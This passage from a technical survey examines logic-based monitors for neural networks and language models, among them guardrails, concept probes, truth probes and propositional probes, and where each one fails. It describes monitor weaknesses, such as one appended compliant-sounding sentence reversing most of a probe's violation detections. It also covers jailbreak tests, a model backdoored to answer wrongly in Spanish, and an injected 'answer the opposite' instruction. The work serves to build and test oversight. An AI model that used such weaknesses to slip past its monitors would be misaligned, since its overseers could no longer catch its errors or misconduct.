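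Suppose the classifiers give 0.7 for "instructions" and 0.3 for "self-harm", and the rule has a weight of 2. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other rules.

| Instructions | Self-harm | Probability before the rule | Probability after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| yes | no (breaks the rule) | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| no | no | 0.21 | 0.36 |

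The probability of self-harm rises from 0.30 to 0.52, and that of instructions falls from 0.70 to 0.48, which nearly removes the contradiction. This is useful for moderation, because the guardrail needs one decision per text. But the value of 0.49 would be worth keeping in a monitor, because it indicates how strongly the two classifiers disagreed.

On six collections of safe and unsafe texts, R²-Guard averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.869, where 1 is perfect. An ensemble that took the highest score from the same classifiers reached 0.816, so the added network helped. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the indirect rules, because the network also learned a weight for each category.

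Kang and Li also report that R²-Guard resists jailbreaks much better than the ensemble, catching 98.7% of attacked prompts compared with 74.7%. All the prompts in this test were harmful, and both systems used a fixed threshold of 0.5. R²-Guard caught 100% of the same prompts before any attack and the ensemble caught 88.3%, so part of the difference may be because R²-Guard gives higher scores to prompts in general.

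Agents are language models that act, for instance by clicking through websites, so a guardrail for them has to judge actions as well as text. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) used GPT-4o to extract rules from laws and company policies and translate them into temporal logic. Before the agent takes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that kind of action. A language model with tools then determines which conditions in those rules are true, based on the agent's actions and what the agent has observed so far.

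The rules have weights, again in a Markov logic network, because some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant. ShieldAgent compares the probability of a situation in which the agent acts with that of the same situation in which it doesn't. For example, with a weight of 2 on the rule "if the agent deletes data, the user has confirmed it", deleting without confirmation would have a probability of 0.12 and not deleting 0.88, because only not deleting satisfies the rule. ShieldAgent would then block the deletion unless its tolerance for the difference was very wide. With confirmation, both situations would satisfy the rule and have equal probability, so the agent could proceed.

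ShieldAgent caught 90.1% of rule violations, with a false positive rate of 4.8%, on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from attacks on web agents. Its logic depends on a language model to fill in the conditions, so if that model wrongly records that the user has confirmed, the rule counts as satisfied and the deletion goes ahead.

The five systems differ in what they read and in how they use their rules:

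| System | Reads | Source of the rules | Use of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | activations | people, or a language model that drafts them | raise an alarm at a match |
| ActivationReasoning | activations | people, or the statements of a test problem | derive concepts and steer the model |
| GateWatch | activations | search over labelled texts | classify a text |
| R²-Guard | text | people | adjust the probability that a text is unsafe |
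| ShieldAgent | actions and observations | policy documents | allow or block an action |

Of these systems, R²-Guard has the clearest constraints between detections, but it reads only text. Its network's only input is a probability for each concept, so GAVEL's classifier could supply these probabilities from activations instead. An engineer could then record the probability that a constraint is broken before the network reconciles the conflicting detections.

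## How concept detections can fit the rules and still be wrong

A constraint between concepts exposes an error only if the error makes two detections conflict. Detections can also be wrong without conflicting. Two detectors may miss the same evidence, or a detector may have learned the wrong meaning for its concept or respond to wording that usually accompanies it. The monitor then either raises no alarm or raises one and reports the wrong reason for it.

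### Errors that coincide

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, each showing a person with one arm in view, the object detector misses 100 of the people and the arm probe misses 200 of the arms. The rule "where there is an arm, there is a person" catches a missed person only if the probe still finds the arm, so the number it catches depends on how many photographs both the detector and the probe miss.

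| Photographs in which both fail | Missed people the rule catches |
|---|---|
| 20 (expected if errors are independent) | 80 of 100 |
| 70 | 30 of 100 |
| 100 | 0 of 100 |

The probe finds 80% of the arms in every row, so its overall accuracy is of little use in predicting how many of the detector's errors the monitor will catch.

Detectors that share layers are likely to fail together. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the effect of sharing using German traffic signs. They replaced the usual separate networks for class, colour and shape with three linear classifiers on one shared backbone, which saves memory and computing time. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

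| Monitor | Separate networks | Shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Weighted rules | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble, no rules | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Strict rules and ensemble | 0.999 | 0.570 |
| Weighted rules and ensemble | 0.999 | 0.989 |

With the shared backbone, the rules alone performed about as well as guessing. Adding weighted rules made the ensemble slightly worse, and adding strict rules made it much worse.

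Kirchheim and Ortmeier expected a drop because shared parameters can make prediction errors coincide, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the three classifiers had only made matching mistakes on unfamiliar images, the rules would have caught fewer of those images but still accepted genuine signs, and adding the rules to the ensemble would have done little harm. Instead, the strict combination had to reject 60% of genuine signs to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, while the ensemble alone had to reject 3%. The strict combination ranks every image that breaks a rule above every image that passes, so most of those genuine signs had probably broken a rule.

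The classifiers apparently contradicted each other on ordinary signs, perhaps because the single network they shared did poorly on the three tasks. Weighted rules would be less affected, since training can lower the weight of a rule that familiar images often break. The experiment shows that a shared backbone can ruin this kind of monitor, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from coinciding errors.

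The place where an error arises in the network also matters. Let h stand for the activations at the layer that the monitor reads. The later layers compute the output from h, and the probe computes its score from h as well:

output = f(h)  and  arm score = p(h)

If the later layers make the mistake, h still contains the evidence of the arm, and the two results disagree. If the earlier layers have already lost that evidence, f and p both start from a faulty h. Any two images with identical activations at this layer get the same output and the same arm score, so no rule that uses only these two values can distinguish them. A check of internal concepts against the output therefore catches errors made after the layer it reads and tends to miss errors made before it.

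The rule check can catch some early errors, because an early error can damage some concepts and spare others. Fog, for example, might hide a face but leave the legs visible. But an early error can also damage nearly all the concepts, as when attacked images that ResNet18 labelled "truck" satisfied most of the comparisons expected of a truck.

If the probe reads an earlier layer, there are fewer layers where the check can miss an error. However, the early layers of a vision network mostly represent colours and textures, so a probe may not find arms there. A second network or a LIDAR sensor shares no layers with the detector, but is more expensive. Even separate networks can make compatible mistakes, as when three of them read an unfamiliar image as a round, blue keep-left sign.

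### Concepts with swapped meanings

A detector can also have the wrong meaning on every image, a known risk in neurosymbolic systems that learn concepts without concept labels. Labelling each concept is expensive, so developers often supply only the correct final answer for each training image and a rule that connects the concepts to the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which the system gives accurate answers that comply with the rule but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

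In their driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. The table shows a network that has learned to detect pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

| What the scene contains | What the network detects | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | yes |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | yes |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | yes |
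| both | both | stop | yes |

The rule holds in every row and every answer is right. More training images of the same kind would not reveal the swap, and neither would a monitor that checks the concepts against this rule.

Swapping the pedestrian and red-light concepts becomes dangerous when the rule changes. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If engineers reuse the concept detectors in the ambulance and a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. Even under the original rule, the explanations are wrong, because when a car stops for a pedestrian, the reported reason is a red light.

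There are other shortcuts besides the exact swap. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a flexible network can read each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 ways to read the concepts and still get every answer right, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

The number of possible shortcuts also depends on the training images, the training objective and the design of the network. Marconato and colleagues show the effect of design with the rule "exactly one of two bits is 1". A network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If the same small network reads each bit separately, the only one left swaps 0 and 1.

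Most probes in the monitors described so far learned from concept labels, which largely avoids this problem. The problem would return if developers trained or selected detectors by how well they satisfy the rules. For example, an "arm" detector that responds to whole people would satisfy the rule "an arm belongs to a person" at least as well as a real arm detector. That detector might still help find people the network missed, since the middle layers could contain evidence of a person that the output lacks, but the reason given with each alarm would be wrong.

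### When rules and labels fix the meanings

More varied training examples can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. Its training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network can fit both sums by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Two more examples rule out this misreading. A pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. A 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then force it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

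Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. Adding the product of each original pair still leaves a wrong reading, contrary to Marconato and colleagues' claim that only the correct one remains, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. Reading the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. A third task, stating whether the first digit is larger than the second, would remove the remaining ambiguity. Without the products, the sums and comparisons would not be enough, since reading 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1 fits both.

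Engineers can also add a rule. In the driving example, they could add that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A network that swaps the two concepts would then break this rule when a pedestrian crosses at a green light, because it would detect both a red light and a green one. This works only if there is a true rule that treats the two concepts differently. Addition has no such rule to add, because any change would turn it into a different operation.

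In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask when a set of rules permits only one assignment of meanings to detectors. They assume that each detector has a different meaning. In one example, four detectors stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. One rule requires the digits of the first and last detectors to sum to 3, and the other requires the same of the middle two. Eight assignments of digits to detectors satisfy both rules.

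Two well-chosen labels resolve this ambiguity. Once an engineer knows that the first detector means 0, the last must mean 3, and only two assignments remain. Labeling the second detector decides between them. In general, with r concepts and N valid assignments, guaranteeing the right one takes at least log_r(N) labels. Here log₄(8) is 1.5, so the minimum is two. In the worst case, engineers must label every detector whose meaning differs between valid assignments.

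One way to test whether rules fix the meanings of concepts is to swap the names of two concepts and see whether a rule breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the rules fix all the meanings, every such swap must break one. But every swap can break a rule even when the rules don't fix all the meanings. Suppose a traffic light changes from green to yellow to red and back to green, and the only rules for its detectors state this order. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but calling green "yellow", yellow "red" and red "green" breaks none, because the order around the cycle stays the same. One labelled example of a green light would exclude this renaming.

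Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for every alternative assignment. When it finds one, their repair procedure permanently assigns the correct meaning to a detector on which the alternative is wrong, then searches again. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the procedure ends, although it may fix more meanings than necessary. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A fast method that works for every rule set is therefore unlikely, because it would show that P equals NP.

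If the rules are too complex for this analysis, engineers can train several networks and compare the concepts they detect. If the networks are equally accurate but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that none has, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misidentify concepts in the others. In the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labels for all combinations. A method that needs fewer labels compares each image with a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes. In theory, it removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation.

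Shortcuts have been harder to prevent in real driving images than this theory suggests. The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, that researchers tested on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. None of the four prevented all shortcuts.

### Detectors that ignore the written rule

Some guardrails receive a rule, such as "delete personal data within ninety days", along with a description of a case, and judge whether the case violates the rule. Sadhu and colleagues describe a guard model that correctly flagged a company for keeping data for 400 days, but still flagged the case when they replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it. They call this failure rule blindness, and report that deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule left accuracy unchanged for every guard model and activation probe they tested.

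They built their own probe from ten pairs of complying and violating texts. They then retrained it with different versions of the rule, using cases from 20 regulatory domains.

| What the probe reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and case | 0.952 |
| Case without a rule | 0.955 |
| Shuffled rule and case | 0.955 |
| Rule from another domain and case | 0.955 |
| Rule without a case | 0.563 |

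None of the 20 domains showed a significant drop when the rule was missing. Two larger Qwen models showed small but significant drops in two domains each.

This result may reflect the texts as much as the probe. If descriptions of violations sound negative, a detector can do well by picking up on their tone, without using the rule. Sadhu and colleagues found strong signs of this. A direction trained to separate positive from negative film reviews reached a mean AUROC of 0.914 on the same cases and was the best of the simple baselines in 14 of the 20 domains.

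Models that used only word counts reached AUROCs from about 0.90 to 0.98 on four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that the audit examined. On one of them, a model exceeded 0.90 using only word counts from the rule, without the conversation to be judged. On a benchmark with labels from human experts, word counts from the document alone still gave 0.957. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a detector applies the rule.

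Sadhu and colleagues built test cases in groups of four, crossing two rules with two scenarios. In one group, a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500. The rules allow this only for balances below a limit that depends on the account type.

| Limit in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | violation | compliant |
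| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | compliant | violation |

In each of the 200 groups of four cases, each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither predicts the answer by itself. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict to both cases that share a scenario, so it gets exactly two of the four right. Random guessing gets all four right in one group out of 16 on average.

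| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| The ten-pair type of probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

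The last row comes from a sample of 40 groups, and step-by-step reasoning uses far more computation than an immediate verdict. This result shows that a fairly small language model can solve the task, but not that written reasoning is the only way to solve it.

The failures have different causes. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify text by a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule, so they could not have followed it. Latent Policy Guard does receive it. Sadhu and colleagues tested this guard on 182 violations it had flagged. Removing the violated rule changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of cases, but replacing it with a rule that permitted the conduct changed the verdict in only 7.1%. The verdict therefore depended somewhat on whether a relevant rule was present, but very little on the rule's content. The guard still identified the position of the violated rule correctly in 91%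 to 95% of cases, so a correct citation is poor evidence that a guard has applied the rule it cites.

The probe does more than count words, although it tied with a word-count model on unfamiliar kinds of text, where both had a mean AUROC of 0.728. Their scores varied widely by type of text. The probe scored 0.783 on the regulatory cases and the word-count model 0.523, but on questions about legal ethics the word-count model led by 0.865 to 0.549. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a text reversed 72.4% of the probe's correct detections of violations, compared with 3.4% for the word-count model.

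### What a separate logic engine changes

Many of the monitors described earlier keep their rules separate from the concept detectors. For example, Kirchheim and Ortmeier compile each rule into operations that a program runs on the predicted concepts, and GAVEL evaluates its rules on a record of detected elements. Such a program applies the stated rule by construction. If the detectors report a retail account with a balance of $2,500, the program finds a violation under a limit of $1,000 but not under a limit of $5,000, and changing the limit requires no retraining.

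This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to verdict. The detectors still learn from examples, as the audited probe did, and can rely on similar cues. If all the training examples of threats sound angry, a "threaten" detector may respond to anger and miss a polite threat. Worse, two detectors may respond to the same cue. If GAVEL's hate-speech detector responded to any mention of an ethnic group, a harmless article about the group's history could match the rule for racist content, even though the program applied the rule correctly.

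The choice of concepts can also reintroduce rule blindness. A detector for "keeps data too long" has an assumed limit built in, so its score would stay the same if the legal limit changed from 90 days to 500. Developers can avoid this by detecting the kind of data and the number of days separately and having the program compare the number with the limit. This requires detectors for quantities as well as topics.

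### Tests for a monitor

The quickest test is to keep the input, replace the rule with one that reverses the correct verdict, and check whether the monitor's verdict changes. Deleting the rule is less informative, as the results for Latent Policy Guard show. A monitor with a separate logic engine should pass if its concepts are correct and independent of the rule. If it fails, one of its concepts may have the old rule built in.

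Swapping the scenario tests the detectors by changing one fact in the input while keeping the rule the same and the wording as similar as possible. The crossed design also works for a single concept. A tester could write messages about taxes and about parcel deliveries, each with and without a threat. The "threaten" score should depend on the threat and stay nearly the same when the subject changes. For the driving network with swapped concepts, an image of a pedestrian at a green light would be enough, provided that someone checks the detected concepts as well as the decision to stop.

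The word-count model should be trained on the same examples as the detector and tested on the same unfamiliar texts. If it does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the detector has found more than vocabulary. An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for a probe whose developers chose the best of many layers. Sadhu and colleagues applied the same selection procedure to random directions, which reached a mean AUROC of 0.71 on the regulatory cases.

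To measure how often the errors coincide, a tester needs labelled cases in which the main model was wrong. The tester counts how often the concept detector also fails on those cases and compares this with its usual error rate. In the invented photographs, the arm probe misses 20% of arms overall. If it misses 70% of the arms of people the object detector missed, the arm rule can catch no more than 30% of those misses. The test set must contain enough faults for a usable estimate, because with only ten faults, a single case moves the result by ten percentage points.

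## Whether a language model's internal truth signals obey logic

Unlike rules about arms or bank balances, the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true applies to every subject, so a monitor can use it whatever a language model is writing about. To apply the rule, the monitor needs a probe that uses the model's activations on a statement to estimate the probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives 0.9 to "the bridge is safe" and 0.8 to "the bridge is not safe", then the probe, the model or both are wrong.

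### Training a truth probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the negation rule to find such a probe. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs yes/no questions but no answers:

1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no".
2. Run both through the language model and record the activations at the last token.
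3. Subtract the average activations of all "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect the word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives a probability p⁺ for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement. Training minimizes the average of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Two values of 0.5 also add up to 1 but favour neither answer, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller value towards 0. The probabilities below are invented.

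| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "yes".

The loss does not distinguish a truth probe from a falsehood probe, because outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and reported the better one, so their evaluation used a little information from the labels that the method does not have.

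Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS answered 71.2% correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS still works when a model's answers get worse comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

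CCS uses the negation rule to train the probe, so a monitor cannot also use that rule as an independent check on what the probe detects. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, that may only mean that training succeeded.

### Other features that satisfy the same rule

Suppose the training set has three questions. A probe gets zero loss if it gives 1 to one statement of each pair and 0 to the other, and there are 2³ = 8 ways to do that. One matches the truth, one reverses it, and the other six are right about some questions and wrong about others. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways. The negation rule relates the two statements within a pair but does not relate one pair to another.

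Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any CCS probe and any labelling of the questions, there is a probe that produces that labelling with the same loss. Using a linear probe narrows the choice, because it cannot represent every labelling of a very large set of questions, but this does not guarantee that only truth remains. Driving networks that learn reasoning shortcuts have the same weakness, since they can satisfy a rule even when their concepts have the wrong meanings.

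Some natural alternatives to truth also flip when a statement is negated, such as whether most people believe it or whether a person mentioned in the text believes it. For example, if a site manager in a report insists that a bridge is safe but the measurements show that it is not, a probe that tracks the manager's opinion could give 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "not safe". The probe would then obey the negation rule perfectly but be wrong about the bridge.

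The feature CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is their wording, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, unsupervised probes failed to reveal knowledge when truth was not the most prominent feature.

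Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, raised a similar objection. They also rebuilt CCS and an earlier supervised truth probe and tested them on negated versions of the statements. The probes did not generalize to these, even when the training data included negated statements. A probe can therefore satisfy the negation rule for statements that end in "yes" or "no" but break it when the negation is a "not" inside the sentence.

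Labels rule out some of the wrong features but not all, because word associations alone can account for much of the signal. In ordinary text, "Paris" occurs near "France" whether or not a model represents any fact about the two. As a baseline, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes rerunning the published probing experiments with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, to see how much of the result remains.

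### Support, contradiction and irrelevant text

Logic also relates statements to each other. If a premise implies a conclusion, accepting the premise should make the conclusion more probable, while an irrelevant sentence should not affect that probability. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four kinds of truth probe meet these expectations, using Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B.

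One collection contained school science questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there support the conclusion that New York's shortest days are in December. The other contained picture descriptions, where "four children are playing in some water" implies that the children are wet. The prompt called each premise correct or incorrect. The table gives the average probability that a logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B assigned to conclusions that follow from the premise.

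| Premise | Science, probe trained without premises | Science, probe trained with premises | Pictures, probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The probes respond to both support and contradiction. When a premise was called correct, the probabilities of conclusions that conflict with it fell to between 0.10 and 0.24. The probes respond much less well when a premise is called incorrect. The values near 0.6 on the science questions could be reasonable, because the model may have learned the premise in training and rightly ignored the claim that it is incorrect. That explanation doesn't work for the pictures, which the model never saw. When the description of children in water is called incorrect, it no longer supports "the children are wet", yet the probability stays at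 0.81.

The larger problem was that irrelevant text also changed the probes' output. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated statement and measured how much the probability changed, relative to the change caused by the real premise. For the science probe trained without premises, the ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios become large whenever the real premise has little effect, and trimming the extreme values only partly corrects for that. Even so, a sizeable part of the change in a probe's output has nothing to do with logic. The 13-billion-parameter model was not consistently better.

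These probes do seem to detect something the model uses. Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for an affirmed premise towards "false". This made conclusions that depended on the premise less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that conflicted with it more probable.

A monitor could use such probes to check the rule "if the premise is true, the conclusion is true", but its threshold for flagging a violation would have to be larger than the shifts in probe scores that irrelevant text causes. Engineers can measure those shifts by inserting random sentences into ordinary prompts and recording how much each score changes.

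### Coherence across many statements

Some contradictions appear only when one looks at three or more statements together. Suppose probes give these probabilities for tomorrow's weather:

- It will be rainy: 0.6
- It will be warm and rainy: 0.5
- It will be cold and rainy: 0.3

If every day is either warm or cold, the last two values should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.8. No two of the three statements conflict, so a monitor that compared them only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

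Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from the given probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. A set is coherent if a single probability distribution over possible states of the world could produce all of it. In symbols, for given probabilities q₁ to qₙ,

incoherence = the smallest value of ℓ(p₁, q₁) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ) over all coherent p

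where ℓ measures how much two probabilities differ, for example by (p − q)². For the weather, the excess is 0.2. Squared distance spreads the correction evenly, so the nearest coherent values are about 0.667, 0.433 and 0.233, and the incoherence is 3 × 0.0667², or about 0.013. The CCS consistency loss is the special case of one statement and its negation, with ℓ = 2(p − q)².

Hess and Levine also consider ℓ functions based on information theory, which penalize the same gap more when the probabilities are extreme. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.1, the penalty is about 0.010 when they are 0.55 and 0.55, but 0.028 when they are 0.95 and 0.15. This suits a monitor because a contradiction between confident readings is more alarming than one between uncertain readings.

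The corrected values are also better forecasts, whichever outcome occurs. This follows from a theorem that Hess and Levine build on, and it holds in the weather example. The table gives the sum of the squared errors over the three statements, so lower is better.

| Actual weather | Original probabilities | Nearest coherent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.900 | 0.887 |
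| Dry | 0.700 | 0.687 |

For language models, Hess and Levine propose training several probes at once, using different layers, several wordings of each statement and many related statements. They expect that a model's beliefs, if it has any, arise from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. Low incoherence would then suggest that the heuristics agree. High incoherence would mean either that the model has no settled belief or that the probes found the wrong signals, and measuring incoherence doesn't distinguish between the two. Low incoherence doesn't prove accuracy either, since the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would be coherent even if it were raining heavily.

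*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests coherence over time. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's taste in price, duration, stops and departure time stays fixed, so an ideal assistant would update its probabilities for that taste by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

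Tsvilodub and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Gemma-2 9B on an ideal assistant's recommendations and another on users' true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases and the second in 69%, while the original model agreed in about a third, which is chance. The researchers then used linear probes to extract each model's probabilities for the user's taste. After the fourth round, the mismatch between these probabilities and the ideal assistant's was 0.25 for the first version and 0.40 for the second, where 0 is a perfect match. Training the probes on the ideal assistant's probabilities does not guarantee this result, because probes trained the same way found none of this structure in the original model.

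The most important finding for monitoring is that the model's recommendations were not reliably closer to the ideal in cases where the probed probabilities were closer to it. A coherence check on these probabilities would therefore have been little help in identifying which recommendations to distrust.

### Reading who has which job

Truth probes assign a number to a given sentence. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead read facts such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the activations. A monitor can compare these facts with the model's answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the approach as probing for concepts and then joining them into propositions.

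Joining the detected concepts correctly is the hard part. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", ordinary probes can detect two names and two jobs, but not who has which job. Feng and colleagues built on evidence that the activations at a word combine two vectors, one for the word's content and one that links it to other words. The linking vector of "Greg" matches that of "nurse" but not that of "physicist".

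They isolated the links in four steps:

1. Give the model a text about two people and two countries, and erase the links by moving both people's linking vectors to their midpoint. The model now has to guess who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
2. Change the activations at a name in one direction and those at a country in another, and see whether the probability of the right answer rises.
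3. Compute this effect for all pairs of directions at once, as a matrix of second derivatives.
4. Keep the 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions. The similarity of two words within these directions measures how strongly they belong together.

The complete probe finds every name, country, food and job in a text, then attaches each country, food and job to the name with the highest similarity. Each test text gave a country, a favourite food and a job for each of two people, six facts in all. The facts were random combinations of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs, so they could not be guessed from word associations. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on sentences from a fixed template and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions.

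The table compares the probes with the model's own answers to questions such as "What is Greg's occupation?" The Jaccard index is the number of facts in both the true list and the reported list, divided by the number in either.

| Text | All six facts right: answers | All six facts right: probes | Jaccard: answers | Jaccard: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
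| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories with an injected instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model with a backdoor | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the fourth row, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The model rarely got all six facts right, although more than half of its individual answers were still correct. The instruction did not affect the probes. In the last row, Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, as an attacker might secretly do. The probes got worse but still recovered much of the information. Pairing correctly read words at random would give a Jaccard index of about 0.33, since three of the six predicted facts would be right and the predicted and true lists together would contain nine distinct facts.

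A third test examined gender bias using texts that stated the gender of people in stereotyped jobs. The model tended to answer with the stereotype even when the text contradicted it. The probes showed the same bias, but much less of it, so part of the error was already in the links between words and part arose when the model answered.

These results are not very surprising. The probes read activations from the words of the story, which the model processes before it reaches the question, so the question cannot have affected those activations. And a model can follow an instruction to answer the opposite only if it has worked out the right answer. The evidence survives these attacks, but the experiment does not show that the probes would catch a model that misread the story, and the gender test suggests that they would not.

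Feng and colleagues measured how accurate the probes are, but not how many false alarms a monitor built on them would raise. The second row suggests that a monitor that flagged every mismatch would raise many, because the probes' list contained an error 45% of the time on stories that the model understood almost perfectly. With three people instead of two, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. The probes also failed on sentences with nested clauses.

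### Tests on more models

Later studies used simpler facts and more models. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models texts in which one name had the value "apple" and another "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens in between, and asked for the first value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, restating the right value near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400.

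*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) covered 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each text assigned tasks to eight entities, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the entities. In the 14 models that made enough errors to analyse, the probe found the right task for about 32% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The best result was 65%. When the researchers changed only which entity the question named, the probe gave the newly named entity's task about half of the time on average. A probe that only detected which tasks the text mentioned would do so 12.5% of the time.

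They also tested whether disagreement between the probe and the model signals a wrong answer, which makes this the most direct test of the method on language models so far. The score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and its negative if they disagree. If the probe is 80% confident in a different task from the one the model named, the score is −0.8, a strong sign of error. This score detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. The improvement came from the comparison, since the probe's confidence alone added nothing.

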